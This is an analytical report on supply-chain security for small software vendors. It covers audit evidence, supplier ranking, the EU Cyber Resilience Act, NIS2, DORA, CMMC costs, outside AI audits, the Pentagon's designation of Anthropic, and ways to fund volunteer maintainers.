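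An auditor who tested release approvals over the summer could have correctly found them all in order. Wang's account does not mention the SOC 2 report, and there is no public sign that the experimental platform was within its scope. Still, the relaxed rule shows how quickly a tested control can change. Under an annual audit, the buyer finds out the following year, if at all. Buyers could close part of this gap by asking suppliers to announce changes to their release rules, which a ten-person company could do in a short email.

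### Whether anybody read it

DeepDelver admits that the author's company adopted Delve's ready-made policies knowing that they described controls it didn't have, because it lacked the staff to rewrite them. The company also published a page on its security before doing any of the work, and the page helped it close deals. These admissions are more believable because they are against the author's interest. They also show that Delve was not solely at fault, since its customers wanted the document and their own customers wanted to have received it.

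Reading an audit report takes an hour or two. The useful parts are the system description, the observation period, the list of excluded suppliers and the table of tests with their exceptions. If a young company's report lists no exceptions, it deserves a second look, because small firms tend to overlook things. IANS advises companies to pick five to ten of their own published controls at random and check that current evidence exists for each. A customer with enough leverage can ask a supplier to do the same on a video call, where it is hard to fake a control.

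### Does assurance predict breaches?

*Cloudy with a Chance of Breach* (Liu, Sarabi and colleagues, 2015) is the best-known academic test of outside monitoring. The researchers collected 258 measurements of organisations' networks that can be made without the organisations' cooperation, such as misconfigured servers and spam coming from their addresses. They then trained a classifier on more than 1,000 reported incidents from 2013 and 2014. It flagged 90% of the organisations that had an incident and 10% of those that had not.

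At those rates, only about one in twelve flagged suppliers would be compromised in the earlier example of 200 suppliers, each with a 1% yearly chance of compromise. On average, two of the 200 will be compromised, and the classifier will flag 1.8 of them. It will also flag 10% of the other 198, or 19.8. The customer can still use the result to decide which 22 suppliers to look at first, but would be wrong to drop all 22.

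The method also suits small vendors badly. It depends on an organisation having its own network addresses, so there is little to measure at a ten-person company on rented cloud servers. The study also predates package worms and uses public incident reports, which overrepresent larger victims. Mingyan Liu, one of the researchers, co-founded a company that sold security ratings.

*Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* (2023), by the insurance broker Marsh McLennan, compared clients' questionnaire answers about their own security with their insurance claims. Clients that hardened their systems, by applying secure standard settings to servers and software, were nearly six times less likely to have had an incident. Multifactor authentication made a clear difference only where clients used it for all remote access, administrator accounts and sensitive data. So a plain "yes" to the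 question "Do you use multifactor authentication?" is almost useless, as is a plain "yes" on having a content security policy.

Marsh sells insurance and advice, and its clients had reason to answer carefully because a false answer can endanger a claim. A supplier that fills in many customer questionnaires has less at stake in each one. The study also can't separate the effect of a control from the general competence of the firms that adopt it, but this matters little when choosing a supplier, because the buyer is looking for signs of competence.

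Certificates are harder to study. Suppliers usually share SOC 2 reports only under a confidentiality agreement, and firms that pay for an audit differ from those that don't in size, customers and attention to security. A comparison of breach rates couldn't separate the effect of the audit from these differences. A genuine Type II report has some value as evidence that somebody at the supplier has thought about security and kept records, but buyers shouldn't infer a probability of breach from it.

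### Ranking three suppliers

A customer with 200 suppliers cannot do all this for each one, so it has to rank them. Most purchasing departments start from spending because they already have the figures. Suppose the chatbot company pays a large cloud provider $600,000 a year, a two-person labelling firm $90,000 and a ten-person gateway maker $12,000 for support. If it divides 40 hours of oversight in proportion to spending, the cloud provider gets about 34 hours, the labelling firm five, and the gateway maker 41 minutes.

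The table scores the same suppliers from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on what they could expose and how hard it would be to leave them. The company runs the gateway on its own servers.

| Supplier | Rank by spending | Access | Data held | Difficulty of replacing | Total | Rank by total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 1 |
| Gateway maker | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Labelling firm | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 3 |

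The gateway maker moves above the labelling firm because its code runs beside the keys to every model account. If the maker also hosted the gateway, every question and answer would pass through its computers, and its data score would rise to 3. Adding scores is crude because the labelling firm comes last despite its 3 for data, and the theft of a contract can't be undone. It is safer to act on every 3, whatever the total.

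Ranking the three suppliers by exposure still doesn't give the right order for spending the 40 hours, because the customer has more influence over some than others. The cloud provider will not fill in a mid-sized company's questionnaire or change its practices on request, but it does publish audit reports. The customer can usefully read which duties the provider leaves to its customers, check those settings and rehearse an outage. Ten hours may cover the oversight itself.

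The gateway maker should get the most oversight time, perhaps 20 hours. The company checks the scope of the supplier's SOC 2 report, spends an hour on a call about how releases happen, and runs an exercise in which that morning's release turns out to be malicious. The exercise shows how many keys staff must replace and how long it takes. An independent code review is another good sign. LiteLLM announced one from the security firm Trail of Bits in November, after its second compromise.

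The chatbot company spends the remaining ten hours on the labelling firm and does not ask it for SOC 2. At the prices DeepDelver quotes, the audit would cost $6,000 to $15,000, or 7% to 17% of what the company pays the firm, and a two-person business has few controls to audit. Instead, the company writes a 90-day deletion rule into the contract, asks for written confirmation each quarter, and reviews who has an account. Moving the work into the company's own storage would cut the data score from 3 to 1, which a questionnaire cannot do.

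A ranking also misses any supplier the company doesn't know about. The joint guidance of March 2026 extends to subcontractors, and for the labelling firm the question is whether freelancers see the documents.

### The burden of questionnaires

Small vendors complain that customers' questionnaires take time they need for security. If the gateway maker has 150 business customers and each sends a form that takes four hours a year to answer, that is 600 hours, about a third of one person's working year. A large cloud provider has a department for this, but at the gateway maker the work falls on the engineer who knows the answers and who would also cancel an exposed key.

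The usual solution is a shared assessment, in which the supplier answers one standard set of questions and gives every customer the same answers. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, publishes such a set for cloud services and keeps a public registry of completed forms. If the gateway maker spends 20 hours on the first answers and then ten minutes on each customer, its total falls from 600 hours to 45. A SOC 2 report similarly lets many customers read the results of one audit.

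Sharing answers also spreads mistakes. If the answers are wrong or a year old, they mislead all 150 customers. DeepDelver alleges that Delve's security pages listed measures its customers had never put in place. Standard questions also can't fit every use, because a customer who runs the gateway's code cares about the release process, while one who uses the hosted service cares more about stored data.

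Customers can accept the shared answers and add a few questions about what they rely on. Customers of the gateway maker could base theirs on LiteLLM's two compromises. Which tools run where the publishing keys are? Who can change the release rules, and who is notified when they do? Which keys leaked in the past year, and when was each one cancelled? An honest supplier with ten staff can answer these in half an hour.

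## Who pays and who answers for a small supplier's security

A small supplier can answer all its customers' security questions and still lack the money to fix the problems they reveal. *Responsibility* is a duty to act that a law or contract assigns. *Liability* is a duty to pay after harm. *Capacity* is the money, staff and access needed to act. A large cloud provider usually has some of each, but when the supplier is small, different parties often hold them.

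In the earlier invented example, a compromise of the gateway start-up cost its customers $100 million. If a court held the start-up liable for all of it, and the start-up had $3 million, including insurance, customers would recover 3% of their losses.

| Supplier | Who must act | Who pays after harm | Who is able to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway start-up | The start-up, under its contracts and partly under EU law | The start-up on paper, its customers for most of the loss | The start-up in part; the registry and build service for much of the rest |
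| Volunteer behind the PDF library | Hardly anyone by law, except companies that sell products containing it | Its users, because open-source licences normally exclude liability | The volunteer in spare evenings; large users if they choose to help |
| Two-person labelling firm | The firm and the customer that sends it documents | The firm on paper; the people named in the documents for harm that money can't undo | Mainly the customer, which can keep the documents in its own storage |

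### The rules in December 2026

Most rules reach small suppliers through their customers.

| Rule | Whom it binds | What it requires about suppliers | What it spares small firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) | Manufacturers of software and connected devices sold in the EU | Care in choosing components, including free ones, and an inventory of them | Fines for a late first warning; unpaid individual maintainers are outside it |
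| NIS2, an EU directive | Mostly medium-sized and large organisations in listed sectors, such as energy, health and cloud services | Managing the risks from direct suppliers, including how they develop software | Most small firms are outside it, with exceptions for some internet services |
| DORA, an EU regulation | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | A register of technology contracts, set contract terms and exit plans for important services | Lighter rules for the smallest financial firms, but no general exemption for small suppliers |
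| EU AI Act, Article 25 | Providers of high-risk AI systems and their suppliers | A written agreement on the information and help the provider needs | Free open-source tools, whatever the firm's size, but not general-purpose models |
| US defence programme CMMC | Contractors and subcontractors that handle certain government information | The same protection from subcontractors that receive the information | Nothing by size, though less sensitive work has lighter requirements |

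The CRA affects small software makers most directly. Under the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, a manufacturer must take care that third-party components do not weaken its product's security. If it finds a flaw in one, it must tell the maintainer and share any fix it has written. It must also keep an inventory of at least the product's top-level dependencies. For a product like the chatbot, that minimum would include the document splitter but could omit the PDF library the splitter depends on.

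These duties mostly start on 11 December 2027, but manufacturers have had to report attacks since 11 September 2026. Under the deadlines on the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, a gateway maker that learns at 9:00 on a Friday that a malicious release is on its customers' machines must send an early warning by 9:00 on Saturday, a fuller notification by 9:00 on Monday, and a final report within a month of that notification. The reports go through one EU platform to a national incident response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

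Mondaq's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act's Vulnerability And Incident Reporting Requirements* stresses that the CRA has no exemption by size or revenue. Micro and small enterprises are exempt only from fines for missing the 24-hour warning deadline, so the gateway maker could miss Saturday's deadline without being fined, but not Monday's. The original wording of this exemption, reprinted in Springlex's *Article 64 Penalties* (2024), mistakenly lifted fines under paragraphs 3 to 9, although the fines for late reports are in paragraph 2. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2025) changed the range to paragraphs 2 to 9.

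The maximum fine is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a maker with €2 million in turnover, 2.5% is €50,000, so the maximum is €15 million. Authorities must consider the firm's size, so a fine near the maximum is unlikely. The AI Act instead caps fines on small and medium-sized firms at the lower of its two limits.

#### Free software

The volunteer behind the PDF library has no obligations under the CRA. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of guidance the Commission published in July 2026, the law does not cover individuals who give software away or people who contribute code but don't control the releases. A donation link does not change this, even if donations exceed the costs, unless they are in practice a price for the software.

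Organisations that support free software meant for commercial use may be *open-source software stewards*. According to OSADL's *What are "Open Source Stewards" in the scope of the CRA?* (2025), the Apache Software Foundation is very probably one. A steward must have a security policy and cooperate with the authorities, but it cannot be fined. Mondaq gives December 2027 as the start of stewards' limited reporting duties, which fits the official text.

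LiteLLM's second malicious release, on 21 October 2026, came about six weeks after manufacturers' reporting duties began. It fits the CRA's definition of a severe incident, which includes putting malicious code on a user's systems. It is less clear whether the company had to report it. The company gives the package away and also sells an enterprise version, and under the guidance a company that does both is a manufacturer only for the paid version. The duty to report probably depended on whether paying customers received the altered files.

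The guidance leaves other gaps. Software that customers use only remotely, such as a hosted gateway, usually falls outside the CRA. A manufacturer's own build system doesn't count as part of its product, though the manufacturer still has to distribute updates securely. The chatbot company has no obligations under the CRA while only its own staff use the chatbot, because it isn't selling a product. If it sold a version for customers to install, it would be responsible for the PDF library in it.

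The Linux Foundation's *Taking Stock of the State of European Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) Compliance* reports that 39% of manufacturers were still unaware of or uncertain about their duties under the act. The foundation published the survey in June, three months before the act's reporting requirements took effect.

#### Duties that reach suppliers through customers

NIS2 requires a hospital or an energy company to consider the weaknesses of each direct supplier, and the buyer's managers can be liable for failures. A ten-person gateway maker will normally be outside the directive but will still get the hospital's security questionnaire. Under DORA, a bank stays fully responsible when it uses an outside technology service. DORA is also stricter than NIS2 about contracts, which must give the bank rights to inspect suppliers of important services. Because DORA depends on contracts, it does little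 about a free package that the bank's programmers install from PyPI.

If the chatbot company used its system to rank job applicants, a use the AI Act treats as high-risk, Article 25 could make it the system's legal provider, even if it had bought the system from someone else. Its paid suppliers would then have to agree in writing to give it the technical help it needs. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

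### CMMC and what proof costs

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is the Pentagon's programme for checking whether contractors protect sensitive information. It has three levels, and Level 2 covers *controlled unclassified information*, which is sensitive but not secret, such as some engineering drawings. A two-person labelling firm that prepared such drawings for a military AI system could need Level 2.

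Contractors have had to meet the underlying security standard since 2017, but for years the Pentagon relied mostly on their own word that they did. A 2022 review by the Pentagon's inspector general found all ten of the research contractors it examined in violation, according to *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. From 10 November 2026, many contractors would have needed an outside assessment, usually valid for three years. The Pentagon suspended that requirement on 13 July 2026, mainly because of its effect on small firms, but kept the self-assessments in place.

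| Source of the estimate | Cost for a small firm | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, outside assessment | About $102,000, including $31,000 for the assessor | Preparing for and going through the assessment |
| Small Business Administration (SBA), outside assessment | About $593,800 | Total cost of compliance |
| SBA, self-assessment | About $388,600 | Total cost of compliance |
| Quote to a five-person firm | Just under $200,000 | Preparation, the assessor and any fixes needed |

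The Pentagon's figure assumes that the required controls already work, which is reasonable in law but often untrue in practice. The totals come from a news release by the SBA (2026), the federal agency for small businesses, which campaigned for the suspension. Its two totals differ by $205,200, about a third of the larger one. If they describe similar firms, dropping the outside assessment would save only that third, because the security standard still applies. The quote, from a witness in MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*, works out to nearly $40,000 an employee.

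The evidence that small firms are leaving defence work is weak. The SBA says many have left or considered leaving, but gives no count. In Air University's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements*, the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, also says the bureaucracy drives small firms away. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that over half of the more than 1,100 responses to a Pentagon request for comment supported the pause, but this doesn't show that any firms have left.

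A Redspin survey reported in MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* points the other way. After the pause, 78.2% of respondents were still working towards certification or already had it, and 21.9% had delayed or slowed down. However, Redspin sells assessments, and a survey of current contractors leaves out firms that have already left defence work. A fair test would follow the same small suppliers before and after the rules and compare them with similar firms outside defence.

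Assessors were also scarce. CSIS counts 92 approved assessment organisations in late 2025, and the SBA puts the number of affected small businesses above 120,000. That is about 1,300 businesses per organisation, though the actual load would have been lower because some businesses could assess themselves.

The rule's requirements stayed in contracts after it was suspended. CSIS reports that large contractors had been asking small subcontractors for Level 2 even when the work did not involve the information it protects, in case later work did. In the Redspin survey, only 23.3% of large contractors were relaxing their demands after the pause, and 10.6% of subcontractors had heard that a customer had paused its requirements. A large contractor can avoid some risk by asking every subcontractor for certification, which the subcontractors pay for.

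The Pentagon's reform task force set out short- and medium-term changes in October, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). Lyndon Lattie, whose five-person firm received the quote, told a congressional hearing in November that the task force saw clearer marking of sensitive information as the best way to reduce the number of firms affected. This seems a better way to cut costs than accepting weaker evidence. A subcontractor whose drawings aren't sensitive needs no certificate, but the theft of sensitive drawings is no less harmful because the subcontractor is small. The Cyber AB, which accredits the assessors and so has an interest in the outcome, argues that there is no substitute for outside assessment. The ten failures the inspector general found support that argument.

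### Outside audits and the Anthropic designation

Large AI companies face a different kind of audit. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The deadline carries out the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies may have to choose auditors before they know the standards.

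Nothing announced so far extends the audits to suppliers. Auditors could still examine how a company manages its suppliers, for example by asking how many of them hold its training data, or whether the tools in its build system can read its publishing keys. Whether they do will depend on the January standards. Mercor and LiteLLM's maker have not signed the accord, and an audit of OpenAI would not show how either company protects itself.

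The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a "supply-chain risk" excludes a supplier instead of checking it. The dispute began when Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. A federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1 on 25 September, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

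The appeals court majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

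The designation is poor evidence about Anthropic's security for other customers, because the dispute was over control of the models, not a break-in or a failed audit. Unlike a supplier that has been assessed, an excluded supplier also gets no list of faults to fix. Anthropic could afford to fight in two courts, but a ten-person vendor with one large government customer might close before the first ruling.

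### Passing duties down by contract

A customer knows what it depends on and can write security requirements into a supplier's contract without waiting for a legislature, as the chatbot company did with its 90-day deletion rule for the labelling firm. But a contract that makes a supplier responsible and liable doesn't give it the capacity to meet the requirements, and the volunteer has no contract.

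Contracts work better when the requirement is cheap and standard. Cyber Essentials, a certificate backed by the British government, covers five basic controls: firewalls, secure settings, software updates, access control and protection from malware. The government requires it for some of its own contracts and reports that organisations with the controls make 92% fewer insurance claims.

Careful firms are more likely to get certified, so that comparison may overstate the effect of the controls. But even if certified firms would have made only half as many claims without the controls, their claims would still have fallen by 84%, from 50 to 8 for every 100 made by uncertified firms. The figure may also reflect differences in who buys insurance and who bothers to claim. Cyber Essentials suits the labelling firm, whose main risks are stolen passwords and infected laptops. It wouldn't have shown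 that LiteLLM's scanner could read its publishing keys, because the controls don't cover how a firm builds software.

### Exempting small firms and making the buyer answer

The CRA applies this approach to volunteers' code by placing the duty on companies that sell products containing it. Those companies earn money from the code and can hire people to check it. Unlike any single customer in the earlier example, they also have a reason to pay for better security upstream.

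An exemption doesn't make the code safer, because a malicious release published with a volunteer's stolen credential does the same damage whatever the volunteer's legal status. Buyers may also respond by dropping small components, or by copying the code and maintaining it themselves, which can leave old flaws in their copies. Manufacturers that want to show they have been careful may send the volunteer questionnaires, which are already a burden on small vendors. The CRA lets the Commission set up voluntary attestation programmes for free software, so that one assessment could serve every manufacturer.

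NIS2's size-based exemption gives a firm just below the limits a reason to stay there, and an important supplier may remain exempt because it has few staff. The CRA's test for free software avoids these problems because it depends on who earns money from the code and who controls it.

### Defaults at registries and platforms

Registries and hosts can build protections such as two-factor authentication, trusted publishing and scanning into their services for every supplier. GitHub, which runs npm, cancelled npm's oldest type of token in December 2025 and limited the life of new publishing tokens to 90 days. Volunteer maintainers get these protections without hiring anyone or needing a customer to ask for them.

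Stricter defaults help only partly. Two months after npm's change, a stolen npm token still worked at Cline, and trusted publishing did not protect TanStack. Stricter defaults can also break old release scripts, and a volunteer who doesn't have time to repair them may stop publishing security fixes.

The more serious objection is that everyone then depends on a few platforms. Microsoft owns GitHub, which stores many projects' source code, builds their releases and runs npm. Microsoft had to take 73 of its own repositories offline in June 2026.

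As an invented example, suppose 1,000 publishers each have a 1% chance of compromise a year, or about ten compromises in an average year. A platform's defaults cut each publisher's chance to 0.3%, but the platform itself has a 0.1% chance of a compromise that reaches all 1,000. The expected number falls to about four, three from individual publishers and one from the platform. Relying on the platform is better on average as long as its yearly chance of such a compromise stays below about 0.7%, but in the worst year all 1,000 publishers are compromised instead of a few dozen. Nobody knows a platform's true risk. Independent rebuilds and copies of packages outside the main registry would limit the worst case.

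Responsibility for PyPI is also unclear. The non-profit foundation behind it charges users nothing, and users could expect little compensation if PyPI failed. Under the recitals reprinted in Springlex's *Article 24 Obligations of open-source software stewards* (2024), hosting software can help qualify an organisation as a steward. A host that qualifies could have duties under the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) but would not face fines.

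### Shared services and paid maintainers

Security has large fixed costs, so it makes sense for small firms to share them. The US National Security Agency gives small and medium-sized defence contractors a free service that blocks connections to known malicious addresses, according to *The CMMC Phase II Suspension*. Its author, Verna, works for Akamai, which supplies the service. The service would have stopped the malware in LiteLLM from sending out stolen keys only after somebody had listed the attackers' new address.

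Connecticut, Massachusetts and Oregon offer grants that small manufacturers can use for CMMC costs. CSIS proposes ten-year federal loans that the government could forgive if the firm performs well. At the November hearing, two small contractors suggested shared online workspaces where suppliers could use sensitive files without building their own secure systems. Allison Giddens, who co-owns a parts manufacturer, warned that the shop floor would still need printed drawings. Data-labelling firms don't need printed drawings, so this limit would not apply to them.

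A firm that spends a security subsidy on paperwork can pass an assessment without becoming any safer. Services that take over a task for the firm, such as blocking malicious addresses or storing files, avoid this problem. But a shared workspace holds many firms' secrets, so an attacker gains more by breaking into it.

Customers could also pay a supplier directly. The earlier $300,000 security programme was worth $500,000 a year to the start-up's customers. If the start-up has 150 customers with equal losses, each would pay $2,000 and gain about $3,300. The chatbot company would pay this on top of the $12,000 it already pays for support. Customers who refuse would still get the safer gateway, but the others would have to pay more, and with fewer than 90 payers, each would pay more than it gains. The start-up can avoid this problem by raising its price for everyone, but the volunteer can't,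 because the library is free.

Under the CRA, companies can fund the volunteer without making them a manufacturer. The recitals state that financial support from manufacturers does not by itself make a project commercial, and the guidance treats separately sold support the same way. Charging for the library itself would make the volunteer a manufacturer, with reporting deadlines and possible fines. An authority setting a fine would have to consider the volunteer's income, but few people would take that risk for a small fee.

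A grant could pay for a second maintainer to approve releases, which would help against a stolen account, but only if someone suitable wants the job. Companies that depend on the library could lend an employee for a few hours a week, and the CRA already requires manufacturers to share the fixes they write. The volunteer would still have to review those fixes before releasing them, so paying for review time would probably help more than sending extra code.
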